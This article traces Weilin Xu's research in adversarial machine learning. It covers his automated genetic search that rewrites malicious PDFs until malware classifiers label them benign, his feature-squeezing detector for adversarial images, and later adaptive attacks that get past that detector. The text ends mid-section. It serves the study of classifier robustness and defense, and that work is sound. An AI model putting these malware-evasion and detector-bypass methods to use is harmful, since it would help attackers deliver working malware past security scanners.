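# Weilin Xu and the robustness of machine learning, from the University of Virginia to Intel Labs

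## Weilin Xu's career and the problem of deceived classifiers

Weilin Xu is a computer scientist at Intel Labs, Intel's research arm. He studies how opponents can fool machine learning models and how to make the models harder to fool. He is best known for two pieces of work from his doctoral years at the University of Virginia. One is a program that rewrites malicious PDF files until malware detectors classify them as harmless. The other is feature squeezing, a method that takes little computation and detects images altered to mislead a neural network. A speaker biography from those years, InfoconDB's *Weilin Xu*, mentions both.

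### From Virginia to Intel

David Evans and Yanjun Qi jointly advised Xu's doctorate in Virginia's Security Research Group, which Evans leads. Evans works on computer security and has taught at Virginia since 1999. According to the University of Virginia's *David Evans*, he co-chaired the program of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences, in 2009 and 2010. Qi works on machine learning. According to the University of Virginia's *Yanjun Qi (Past)*, she finished a PhD at Carnegie Mellon in 2008 and spent five years in the machine learning department of NEC's American laboratory before moving to Virginia in 2013.

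Xu's subject needed both security and machine learning. Security research assumes an opponent who looks for a system's weakest point, and judges the system by how it holds up there. Machine learning research explains how a model arrives at its decision rule, which helps researchers guess where the rule will fail. The National Science Foundation funded the collaboration with a grant, planned for 2016 to 2019, to develop automatic ways of testing classifiers and hardening them against adversaries. Qi's grant page at the University of Virginia lists her as principal investigator and Evans and Westley Weimer as co-investigators.

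Xu and his advisers shared their work under the name EvadeML, with a website and open code. The UVA Security Research Group listed it as its project in adversarial machine learning, the study of how models behave under attack. Xu has pinned the code for the PDF attack and for feature squeezing to the top of his GitHub account. Qi's research group, QData, announced another release, EvadeML-Zoo, in *EvadeML-Zoo Benchmarking and Visualization AE Tool is released*. It packages eight trained neural networks and nine attacks with three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs of many kinds of object). Researchers can plug in a new model, attack or defense and compare it with the others under the same conditions. Shared code matters in this field because confidence in a defense comes from failed attacks, and outsiders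 need the code to try new ones. Xu ended his slides for the 2018 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) by pointing the audience to EvadeML-Zoo to reproduce the results.

Xu defended his dissertation, on using domain knowledge to make models more robust, on April 15, 2019. QData's announcement, *Weilin’s PhD Defense*, lists the committee as Vicente Ordonez (chair), Homa Alemzadeh, Xu's two advisers, and Patrick McDaniel, a security researcher who had published attacks on neural networks. The UVA Security Research Group later congratulated Xu on passing.

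No public source says when Xu joined Intel. Evans's list of former students, the University of Virginia's *Research Students of David Evans*, gives Intel in Hillsboro, Oregon, as Xu's first employer after the doctorate and describes the job as adversarial machine learning research. Xu also co-wrote *Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, July 2020), which is about training medical models across hospitals that do not share their patient data. The paper lists Intel first among its affiliations.

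Xu appears to still hold this post. Intel's profile page *Weilin Xu* listed him as a research scientist in July 2026, with adversarial and privacy-preserving machine learning as his main interests. *Xe-Forge* (Spoczynski, Fleischer and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to speed up code for Intel's graphics processors, and its co-authors include a Weilin Xu of Intel Corporation. Only the name and employer suggest that this is the same person, since none of his known earlier co-authors worked on the paper.

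Such care is necessary because several researchers share the name. The dblp entry for Weilin Xu mixes the security papers with work on low-power radio transmitters and on water pressure on plunge pool slabs. An affiliation with Virginia or Intel is enough to tell most of the papers apart, as are co-authors such as Evans, Qi, or Cory Cornelius and Jason Martin, who worked with Xu on the Intel papers.

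The remaining public record consists of technical papers, talks and code. Searches under Xu's name have turned up no statement by him on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or AI regulation, but this does not indicate what his views are.

### Why an accurate classifier can still fail

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as malicious or benign. To build one that detects malware, an engineer collects thousands of files whose class is already known and turns each file into a list of numbers, called features, such as its size or the number of scripts it contains. The model uses adjustable parameters to combine these numbers into a prediction. During training, the model processes the files repeatedly, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly each time so that the predictions match the known classes more often. The engineer then measures accuracy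 on files held back from training and deploys the classifier if the score is high enough.

That score is an average, and it holds for inputs that resemble the ones in the test. Notes from *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2018), a University of Virginia seminar that Evans coordinated, identify the underlying problem as the assumption in machine learning methods that training and test data come from the same distribution. An opponent who picks the inputs doesn't have to follow that distribution.

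A detector that catches 99.9 percent of malicious files can still fail against an attacker who chooses which file to send. If the attacker draws 1,000 malicious files at random and tries each on a private copy of the detector, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The attacker then sends only a file that got through, so the detector stops nothing even though its accuracy has not changed.

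Real attackers do better than chance because they can start from the file they want to deliver and change it. At a security conference in February 2017, Evans (2017) explained why this tends to work. Security classifiers learn from samples of past attacks, which often differ from benign files in superficial ways that are easy to modify. If most of the malicious PDFs in the training set happen to lack an author's name, a model may learn to treat a missing name as a warning sign. An attacker can easily add a name and leave the harmful part of the file unchanged.

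An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, without changing the classifier itself. *SoK* (2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. During training, an adversary can alter or inject samples so that the model learns something false. Once the model is running, an adversary can craft inputs to obtain a chosen output, or query the model many times to extract a copy of it. Both the PDF attack and the feature squeezing defense apply to running models.

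In image recognition, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known case comes from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. Evans (2017) used it to introduce the subject in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*. A network labels a photograph "panda". After an attacker adds a pattern of noise scaled by a factor of 0.007, the network labels it "gibbon", though the two pictures look the same to a person.

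Written out, the attacker holds an original input *x*, which the classifier *f* labels correctly, and looks for an altered input *x′* such that

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, x') \leq \varepsilon .$$

Here *d* is a measure of distance and ε is the largest change allowed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack, which is usually harder, needs a particular wrong answer, so if *f*(*x′*) has to be "gibbon", "bear" doesn't count.

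### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation is the difference between the original and the altered input, and researchers usually measure it in one of three ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed by any amount.

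An image might have four gray pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One attacker changes the first and last pixels greatly, and another changes all four slightly.

| Altered image | Largest change (L∞) | Euclidean distance (L2) | Pixels changed (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |

The second attacker has made the smaller change by the first two measures and the larger one by the third. A claim that a model withstands small perturbations therefore means little without the measure and the limit. A defense that works well against faint noise across the whole picture may do badly against a few pixels changed to glaring colors.

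All three distances are used to approximate whether a person would still see a panda, which is what the attacker cares about, and they can be poor approximations. If four pixels alternate between black and white and the pattern shifts by one place, every pixel changes as much as it can, but a viewer still sees stripes. The distances hardly apply to malware, since nobody looks at the bytes of a PDF. The altered file must still do its damage, however much of it has changed. Evans thought the mismatch was serious. In the abstract of one of his talks, on the page at the University of Virginia, he called for a better definition of adversarial examples and more work on how classifiers and people perceive samples differently. His June 2017 talk on the work with Xu and Qi was titled *Adversarial Machine Learning: Are We Playing the Wrong Game?* (Evans, 2017).

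### What the attacker knows

How hard it is to find an adversarial example depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and every parameter, and if the model is a neural network, can use calculus to guide the search. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error grows as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker then brightens or darkens each pixel slightly to raise the error, checks the model's label, and repeats the step if necessary. A few rounds are often enough to fool an undefended network.

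A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, which may be a score or just a verdict. The attacker can try changes to the input and keep those that move the score in the desired direction. The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack it with the white-box method. Inputs that fool the substitute often fool the real target too, so keeping a model secret offers less protection than one might expect.

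An attacker who knows the model may not know the defense. Suppose a company places a detector in front of its image classifier to screen out adversarial examples. A static attacker prepares examples against the classifier alone, unaware that the detector exists. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and looks for an image that both fools the classifier and gets past the detector. A white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the classifier, can still be static if they don't know about the detector.

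Success against a static attacker is a weaker result than success against one who adapts to the defense. Anyone with a reason to break a defense will eventually learn how it works, and published defenses come with a full description. In his NDSS slides, Xu explicitly discusses adaptive adversaries and describes the contest between attackers and defenders as an arms race.

Researchers in other branches of security can often quantify an attacker's chances. In his September 2017 talk, Evans put the probability that a random guess succeeds in cryptography at 2⁻¹²⁸ and said a proof was required. For system security he gave 2⁻³². His figures for adversarial machine learning were far larger, and he described proofs there as rare.

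In the absence of proofs, the most common way to harden a model is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. At each step the engineer takes a batch of ordinary inputs, attacks the model in its present state to find a damaging perturbation δ for each input *x*, and then adjusts the parameters θ so that the model gives the right label *y* anyway. In symbols, training looks for

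$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum is the attacker's move, the worst change within the limit ε. The outer minimum is the defender's reply, averaged over the training data.

If the attack takes ten gradient steps, the method requires roughly eleven times as much computation per model update as ordinary training. It also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. The resistance it gives depends on the attack used in the inner step. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel may still fail when the changes are stronger, or when an attacker completely changes a few pixels.

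## Evading PDF malware classifiers, 2015 to 2016

In his first well-known study, Xu investigated whether a program could, without expert guidance, take a malicious file that a classifier detects and produce a version that does the same harm but is labeled "benign". Earlier evasion attacks had mostly relied on tricks devised for one particular classifier. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) wanted a general test for security classifiers and chose PDF malware as the case study. They released the paper on December 21, 2015, with a short note, *Evading Machine Learning Classifiers* (2015). The paper appeared at NDSS in February 2016.

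A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, that refer to one another and form a tree. Malicious PDFs typically carry code in one of these objects and exploit a flaw in the program that displays the file. The tree structure suits an automatic search because a program can easily delete a branch or insert one from another file.

### PDFrate and Hidost

PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the training data. A file's score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious, and the usual threshold is 0.5. The features include metadata, such as the author and creation date, and the counts, positions and lengths of objects. Xu and colleagues attacked Mimicus, an open reimplementation that uses the 135 of PDFrate's 202 features that its developers had documented.

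Hidost is a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its score is a file's distance from the boundary between them, positive for malicious files and negative for benign ones. Its features are 6,087 common structural paths, which are routes from the root of the file's tree to an object. Each feature is 1 if the file contains that path and 0 if not.

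Both classifiers' developers reported accuracy of about 99 percent or more. Hidost's developers also claimed that it resisted evasion. They tested it against what they considered the strongest conceivable mimicry attack, in which malware imitates benign files, and the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

### The search

The attack uses genetic programming, a search method modeled on natural selection. It starts from one malicious PDF, the seed, and makes 48 variants. Each object in a variant has a one in ten chance of changing. The program may delete the object, replace it or insert another after it, using material from three benign PDFs. Because the changes are random, many of them break the malware.

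The researchers use a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to find the broken variants. It opens each file in an old version of Adobe's reader and records which internet addresses the file tries to contact. If the addresses match the seed's, the variant has kept its malicious behavior. This is much easier than recognizing malware in general because the researchers already know which behavior to look for.

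The program also sends each variant to the classifier and combines the two answers into a fitness score. For PDFrate the rule is

$$\text{fitness}(x)=\begin{cases}0.5-\text{PDFrate}(x) & \text{if the malicious behavior survives,}\\ \text{the lowest possible score} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A positive fitness means the variant still works and PDFrate classifies it as benign. If no variant reaches that point, the program keeps the fitter ones, replaces the broken ones with the seed or a good earlier variant, and changes them all again. It stops after 20 generations. It also saves the sequences of changes that worked and tries them on the next seed, which speeds up the search considerably.

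In one example from the paper, PDFrate gave the seed a score of 0.998, so its fitness was 0.5 − 0.998 = −0.498. The program then inserted pages from a benign document. The malicious code still ran, but the score dropped to 0.43. This raised the fitness to 0.07, and the search had succeeded.

### Results and a correction

Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a public archive. Only 1,414 of them showed network activity in the sandbox, and 1,384 distinct files remained after the researchers had unpacked and rebuilt them. PDFrate detected 1,378 of these and Hidost only 502. The 500 files that both detected became the seeds. All of them exploit one of two flaws in old versions of Adobe's reader, so the sample is narrow. Xu and colleagues argued that this doesn't exaggerate the attack's effectiveness, because a real attacker can build a test environment for whatever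 malware they want to send.

The search found a working variant for all 500 seeds against both classifiers. On one desktop computer, the search took under six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost, or roughly 16 and 5 minutes per seed. The sandbox took most of that time. Inserting a single page object was enough to evade PDFrate for 155 seeds, while the longest successful sequence had 354 changes.

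Xu and colleagues then tested the variants made against each classifier on the other one. Variants made against Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 seeds, though Evans later gave the number as 387. Variants made against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two seeds. Changing a file's structure to evade Hidost also shifts the counts and positions that PDFrate uses, but the changes that evaded PDFrate had little effect on the paths that Hidost uses.

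Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) later corrected the Hidost result. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, they found that a flaw in the attack code had made it evaluate the wrong feature vectors. When they fixed the flaw and repeated the attack on 100 seeds, Hidost withstood it for 16 of them rather than none. Both cross-evasion counts involve Hidost, so they may be wrong too. The flaw might also explain why such an accurate classifier had detected only 502 of 1,384 malicious files.

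Still, a detector that fails 84 percent of the time against an automatic attack isn't robust. A newer version of Hidost failed 98 percent of the time in the same tests.

### What the classifiers had learned

Xu and colleagues also examined why such simple changes worked. In the example above, the number of font objects had gone from 0 to 70, and this affected the score far more than any other feature. Making only this change in the seed's feature vector lowered the score by 0.114, to about 0.88, which is still clearly malicious. Setting the font count back to zero in the evasive variant raised the score by 0.392, to about 0.82, so PDFrate would have detected the file again.

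A missing font was a very good sign of malware in the training data, even though fonts have nothing to do with the attack. People who write PDF malware rarely include any text, while almost every ordinary document has some. Hidost relied on a similar pattern. Ordinary PDF software writes metadata into its files and malware authors tend to leave it out, so the search inserted metadata in 2,507 of the 2,859 variants it made against Hidost.

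Xu and colleagues called such features non-robust, meaning that an attacker can change them without disturbing the malicious behavior. They suspected that all the features of both classifiers were of this kind, in which case deleting the worst ones would not have solved the problem. They didn't expect more training data to help much either, because nobody can collect future malware. They recommended deeper features that depend on what a file's contents mean and do.

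### Why real files matter

With images, an attacker can alter the model's input directly. Any small change to the pixels gives another valid picture. A malware classifier instead works on a feature vector φ(*p*) computed from a file *p*, and the attacker has to deliver a file. The attack must find a *p′* such that

$$f(\varphi(p'))=\text{benign}\quad\text{and}\quad \text{behavior}(p')=\text{behavior}(p).$$

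The sandbox check takes the place of the limit ε. In the font example the file grew from 36 to 504 kilobytes.

Many feature vectors correspond to no working file, or to no file at all. For instance, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker can't add one and reduce the file's size without changing something else. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers generally attack malware detectors with real programs. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked several classifiers by changing feature vectors without restriction, and on average the classifiers withstood 0.62 percent of the attacks. When the researchers turned the altered vectors into real PDFs, the average rose to 94.25 percent, because the changes had often broken the malware.

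Researchers who work only with vectors can also underestimate attackers. Several earlier studies assumed that attackers could only add content, because deleting anything might break the malware. But 2,077 of the 2,859 variants against Hidost combined additions with deletions, and the sandbox confirmed that they still worked. Another 761 only added content, the kind of attack Hidost's developers thought they had ruled out.

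### Attacks without scores

The search generously assumes that the attacker sees a numerical score for every variant and can submit thousands of them, and that the classifier never changes in response. Xu and colleagues thought hiding the scores might make their method infeasible, but they didn't consider this a real remedy because an attacker might build a similar classifier and work on that one.

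Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the classifier's scores, only whether it accepts or rejects a file. Their program applies random changes to a file and counts how many it takes before the file stops being malicious (*m*) and how many before the classifier accepts it (*r*). It then scores the file as *m* − *r*. One seed lost its malicious behavior after 42 changes on average, while Hidost accepted it after 60, for a score of −18. The program continues from the variants with the highest scores. Once the score is positive, the classifier accepts the file while it is still malicious.

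This method evaded both classifiers for all 500 of Xu's seeds. It also did better than Xu's when Dang and colleagues made the classifiers stricter and allowed at most 2,500 queries per seed. With PDFrate's threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.35, it succeeded for 35 percent of the seeds and Xu's method for 26 percent. Against a stricter Hidost, the rates were 62 and 50 percent. A stricter threshold doesn't stop the attack, but it seems worth having, especially since PDFrate's developers had reported that accuracy on ordinary files barely changes with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8.

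Commercial scanners usually show only the verdict. Evans (2017) reported in *Classifiers Under Attack* that 179 of 380 malicious files got past Gmail's scanner after a couple of simple changes.

### Retraining and conserved features

An obvious defense is adversarial training on the evasive variants. Evans presented an early attempt with the newer Hidost classifier. After two rounds, the attack needed more generations to succeed, but the classifier flagged 53 percent of Contagio's benign files as malicious, and 85 percent of a second benign set. The variants are full of material from benign documents, so the model had probably learned to treat that material as a sign of malware. Adding more benign files to the training data brought the evasion rate down to 11 percent with a false positive rate of 7 percent, which would still block 7,000 PDFs a day at a mail service that scans 100,000 harmless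 ones.

Tong and colleagues had more success when they retrained the older Hidost over ten rounds, using variants of only 40 seeds. The share of attacks it withstood rose from 16 to 96 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files. False positives may have stayed low because they used so few seeds. But the robustness was specific to Xu's attack. Most of the classifiers hardened this way failed every time against MalGAN, which trains a neural network to choose features to add.

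Tong and colleagues base their own proposal on what they call conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the malware. They found eight among the 6,087 paths of the older Hidost. A classifier that used only these eight withstood all of Xu's attacks but made too many mistakes on ordinary files. They therefore kept all the features and trained against simulated attacks that could change any feature except the conserved ones. The older Hidost then withstood 87 percent of Xu's attacks, the newer one withstood all of them, and both withstood every MalGAN attack.

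This partly answers Xu's worry that no feature in these classifiers was robust. A few were, although they were poor at telling malware from ordinary documents. Some attacks still succeeded. In reverse mimicry, the attacker inserts malicious code into a benign PDF and can put it on a path that Hidost doesn't check.

### Proofs for limited changes

If Xu's method finds a variant that evades a classifier, the classifier isn't robust. A search that finds none doesn't prove robustness, because a longer search or a skilled person might find one. Certified robustness addresses this with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the prediction.

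Chen and colleagues defined the limit by the main branches of the PDF tree. One guarantee covers any insertion under one branch, and another covers deletions within one branch. For each malicious file, they calculated bounds on the classifier's output over every such change at once, and they trained the network to classify even the worst case as malicious. The proof held for 92.27 percent of the test files on average across three guarantees. The false positive rate was 0.56 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for ordinary training.

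An attacker can exceed the limit. Chen and colleagues ran an improved version of Xu's search with no restriction on the changes, and it eventually evaded this model for every seed. It needed up to 21 times as many changes as against the other models, so the guarantee made evasion harder. A second model, with a further guarantee against insertions anywhere in the file, still detected 44 percent of the seeds after a three-week attack designed to evade it. Its false positive rate was 1.89 percent.

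### Malware detection in 2025 and 2026

False positives became a bigger problem on more varied files. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the hardened classifiers of Tong and Chen and tested them on Contagio and on a larger, more diverse collection. They also built a classifier that follows Xu's advice about deeper features. It translates each PDF object into something like program code, uses a language model to represent the meaning of that code, and analyzes how the objects refer to one another.

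| Classifier | False positive rate, Contagio | False positive rate, larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, rebuilt | 1.9% | 25.3% |
| Tong and colleagues, rebuilt | 5.0% | 12.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.07% | 4.8% |

The new classifier also detected every file in a reverse mimicry attack, while the two older ones detected somewhat more than half. This is a strong result, but only against a static attacker. The study's other three attacks altered the classifier's internal representation of a PDF and produced no real files. A search like Xu's, which modifies working malware in response to the classifier's output, would be a harder test.

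In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found a similar pattern for a Windows malware detector that its operators update regularly as malware changes. A white-box attack on the detector's feature vectors always succeeded. A black-box attack succeeded 13 percent of the time. It rewrote real programs without changing what they do, using the detector's scores to guide the search much as Xu's did. Adversarial training cut these rates to as little as 3.2 and 5.1 percent respectively, but training against one attack gave no protection against the other.

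## Feature squeezing and the attacks on it, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 Xu moved from attacking PDF classifiers to defending image classifiers. Most defenses at the time changed the neural network itself, for example through adversarial training. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) left the network unchanged and simplified its input. They released a first version in April 2017 and presented the final one at NDSS in February 2018.

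A pixel in a standard color picture can take about 16 million values, yet people easily recognize most things in black and white. If a classifier doesn't need the extra detail either, the detail mainly gives an attacker room to hide a perturbation. Feature squeezing reduces this detail, turning many slightly different images into the same simpler one. Ideally this removes a perturbation but keeps the content of an ordinary picture. Squeezing should then change the network's prediction far more for an adversarial example than for an ordinary picture, so a large change suggests that the input is adversarial.

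Detecting an attack is useful even if nobody can recover the right label. Xu and colleagues gave the example of a drone that returns to base when it detects one. The operator of an online classifier could also block a client who keeps submitting suspicious inputs. That would hamper a search like Xu's PDF attack, which fails many times before it succeeds.

### Three squeezers

The first squeezer reduces the bit depth, which is the number of bits that store each pixel's brightness. For a brightness *x* between 0 and 1 and a new depth of *i* bits, the squeezed value is

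$$\frac{\text{round}\big(x\,(2^i-1)\big)}{2^i-1}.$$

With three bits, 2³ − 1 = 7, so a pixel of 0.60 becomes round(4.2)/7 = 4/7, or about 0.57. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.63, the result is round(4.41)/7, which is also 4/7, and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 0.65, the result is round(4.55)/7 = 5/7, or about 0.71, so rounding turns a change of 0.05 into one of about 0.14.

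Bit-depth reduction works best against small changes spread over many pixels. One bit per pixel is enough for MNIST's handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. Reducing the images to one bit raised the network's accuracy on one set of L∞ adversarial examples from 0 to 100 percent and lowered its accuracy on ordinary digits only from 99.43 to 99.33 percent. It did nothing against an L0 attack that changed a few pixels completely, because a pixel changed from black to white is still white after rounding.

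Median smoothing counters those attacks by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If eight pixels in a three-by-three window are dark and an attacker has made the ninth white, the median is dark, so the white dot vanishes. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with a two-by-two window raised accuracy against the same kind of L0 attack from 0 to more than 80 percent. But it also blurs small photographs, and accuracy on unattacked ones fell from 94.84 to 89.29 percent.

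For each small patch of the image, non-local smoothing finds similar patches in a larger area and averages them. Random noise tends to cancel out, while edges stay sharp. The method reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs less than median smoothing did. It worked about as well as median smoothing against many faint perturbations but helped little against L0 attacks.

Xu and colleagues warned against relying on the squeezed image alone. An attacker could set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51, which looks plain gray to a person. One-bit rounding would then turn that image into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

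### From squeezing to detection

The detector avoids this problem by comparing predictions. The network *g* gives each image a list of probabilities, one for each class. The detector runs the network on the original image and on each squeezed version, adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities, and keeps the largest total:

$$\text{score}(x)=\max_j \big\|g(x)-g(s_j(x))\big\|_1 ,$$

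where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the squeezers. It flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold *T*.

Suppose there are three classes, and the network gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) for the original image and (0.1, 0.9, 0) for the squeezed one. The score is |0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0| = 1.6. This is close to the maximum of 2, which occurs when the network is completely confident in a different class for each image.

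The researchers set the threshold using only legitimate images, choosing a value that at most 5 percent of them exceeded. This makes the detector easy to set up, because training it requires no adversarial examples. Running it takes more computation, because a detector with three squeezers needs four predictions per image.

The threshold was 0.0029 for MNIST, since squeezing hardly affects the predictions for ordinary digits. It was 1.1402 for CIFAR-10, high enough that an adversarial image can pass even if squeezing changes its predicted label. For example, if squeezing changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6, 0), the score is only 1.0.

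### Attackers unaware of the detector

In an early paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested feature squeezing against three new attacks by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The attacks, one for each distance measure, found smaller perturbations than any earlier method. Smoothing the images with a two-by-two median filter reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from nearly 100 percent to below 6 percent. A detector based on the same filter classified 98.80 percent of images correctly on MNIST and 87.50 percent on CIFAR-10, where it wrongly flagged 20 percent of legitimate images. The researchers attributed this to a poor network, which labeled only 78.3 percent of ordinary images correctly.

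For the NDSS paper, they used better networks and tested eleven attacks, counting each targeted attack twice because they chose the wrong label in two ways. They started from 100 correctly classified images per dataset. They left out one attack on MNIST because the images it produced were unrecognizable, and two on ImageNet because their computer ran out of memory.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Successful attacks detected | False positive rate |
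|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth, median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, median, non-local | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, median, non-local | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These are averages over the attacks, and a real attacker would choose the one that works best. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98 percent of the Carlini/Wagner examples but only 20.8 percent of those from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the oldest and simplest attacks. FGSM takes a single gradient step and needed about 0.02 seconds per image, while some of the Carlini/Wagner attacks took several minutes. It fooled the undefended network on 85 percent of the images. If the detector caught about a fifth of those, roughly two thirds of all attempts would have fooled the network and escaped detection.

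Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM did well because it makes larger changes than the newer attacks. In the earlier note, they had made the related point that the Carlini/Wagner attacks are easy to undo partly because they look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The search stops soon after it crosses the boundary between two classes, so a slight blur can push the image back. This made the attacks fairly easy for the detector to catch, even though they had looked the hardest for a classifier to resist.

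Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with MagNet, a defense that Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen developed independently. MagNet also compares predictions before and after filtering, but its filter is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. Xu and colleagues adjusted their thresholds to match MagNet's lower false positive rates, 0.40 percent on MNIST and 1.28 percent on CIFAR-10. MagNet then detected 95.61 percent of successful attacks on MNIST, compared with 78.75 percent for feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 61.88 percent and MagNet 50.46 percent. The stricter thresholds had lowered feature squeezing's detection rate by about 20 percentage points on each dataset.

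Feature squeezing can also be combined with adversarial training. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network labeled only 14.84 percent of adversarial examples correctly when the perturbations reached 0.4, beyond the 0.3 it had trained on. Rounding each pixel to one bit before classification raised this to 94.21 percent. The attacker again did not know about the squeezer.

### Attackers who know about the detector

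Against feature squeezing, an adaptive attacker needs an image *x′* such that

$$f(x')\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(x')\leq T .$$

In the May 2017 note, Xu and colleagues left attackers who adapt to the defense for later work and said that adapting appeared to be "non-trivial". A few months later, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defenses combine into a strong one, using an early version of feature squeezing as one of their cases. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, they reported that they had evaded its detector for every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

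Their attack pushes the network toward the wrong label on the original and smoothed images at the same time. Rounding is harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to change the pixel. He and colleagues left the rounded image out of the gradient calculation, restarted the search from many random points, and kept the results that happened to score below the threshold.

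The detector made the attack harder. Compared with an undefended network, it raised the average L2 distance from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues still considered these perturbations small, and on CIFAR-10 their adversarial examples had a lower average score than the original photographs.

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code from He's team and ran it on their final MNIST detector. He's team had used the earlier version's threshold of 0.3076, about a hundred times higher than the new one. The attack succeeded less often against the new detector and a different network. Its success rate also fell when Xu's team drew the cutoff for one-bit rounding at random around 0.5, so that the attacker couldn't know it exactly.

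| Attacker's goal | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attacker prepares for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| The next digit | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| The least likely digit | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

In the last column, the attacker looked for images that worked with three different cutoffs. This restored much of the attack's lost success, and for the hardest goal the success rate was slightly higher than against the fixed cutoff. The perturbations also grew, and many of the images became unrecognizable.

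Xu and colleagues thought that even the rates in the first column were misleading, because the attack could change any pixel by any amount. When they clipped each pixel's change to at most 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1 percent for the first goal and 0 for the other two. In their NDSS slides, they concluded that feature squeezing gives the defense an advantage in the arms race.

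### What clipping measures

An attack designed to stay within the limit can succeed where an unlimited attack fails after its changes are clipped. Suppose an attack works once the changes to an image add up to 1.8. An unlimited search might change two pixels by 0.9 each. Clipping these changes to 0.3 leaves a total of 0.6, so the attack fails. An attacker who knew the limit could change six pixels by 0.3 each and succeed. The figures of 0 and 1 percent are therefore only minimums for what an attacker could achieve within the limit.

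For MNIST the true rate may still be low. If a pixel's brightness is below 0.2 or above 0.8, no change of less than 0.3 can move it across the 0.5 cutoff. In a digit with only such pixels, changes that small can't alter the one-bit image or the network's prediction for it. If that prediction is correct and confident, any attack that makes the network mislabel the unsqueezed image also produces a high score. Real digits have some gray pixels along the edges of their strokes, so an attacker can still change a few pixels in the one-bit image.

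This argument fails for color photographs. Five-bit rounding has steps of only about 0.03, so small changes can alter the squeezed image, and the CIFAR-10 threshold allows large disagreements. Xu and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on their color detectors because they lacked a suitable implementation of non-local smoothing. The best evidence from that time is the CIFAR-10 attack by He, though it was run against a simpler detector and another network. The average L2 distance in that attack was 0.601, smaller than the 0.863 that Xu's team measured for ordinary FGSM examples on the same dataset, so evading the detector did not seem to require conspicuous changes.

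### Turning up the strength

QData announced EvadeML-Zoo on December 12, 2017. A few months later, Sharma and Chen tested the published detectors with the same networks and thresholds in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018).

They used standard attacks, not ones designed for the detector, and raised a setting called confidence, which controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed all the others. A higher value pushes the image deeper into the wrong class, so squeezing is less likely to return it to the correct one. Xu's team had used a value of 10. The table gives the results for the Carlini/Wagner L2 attack when any wrong label counts as a success.

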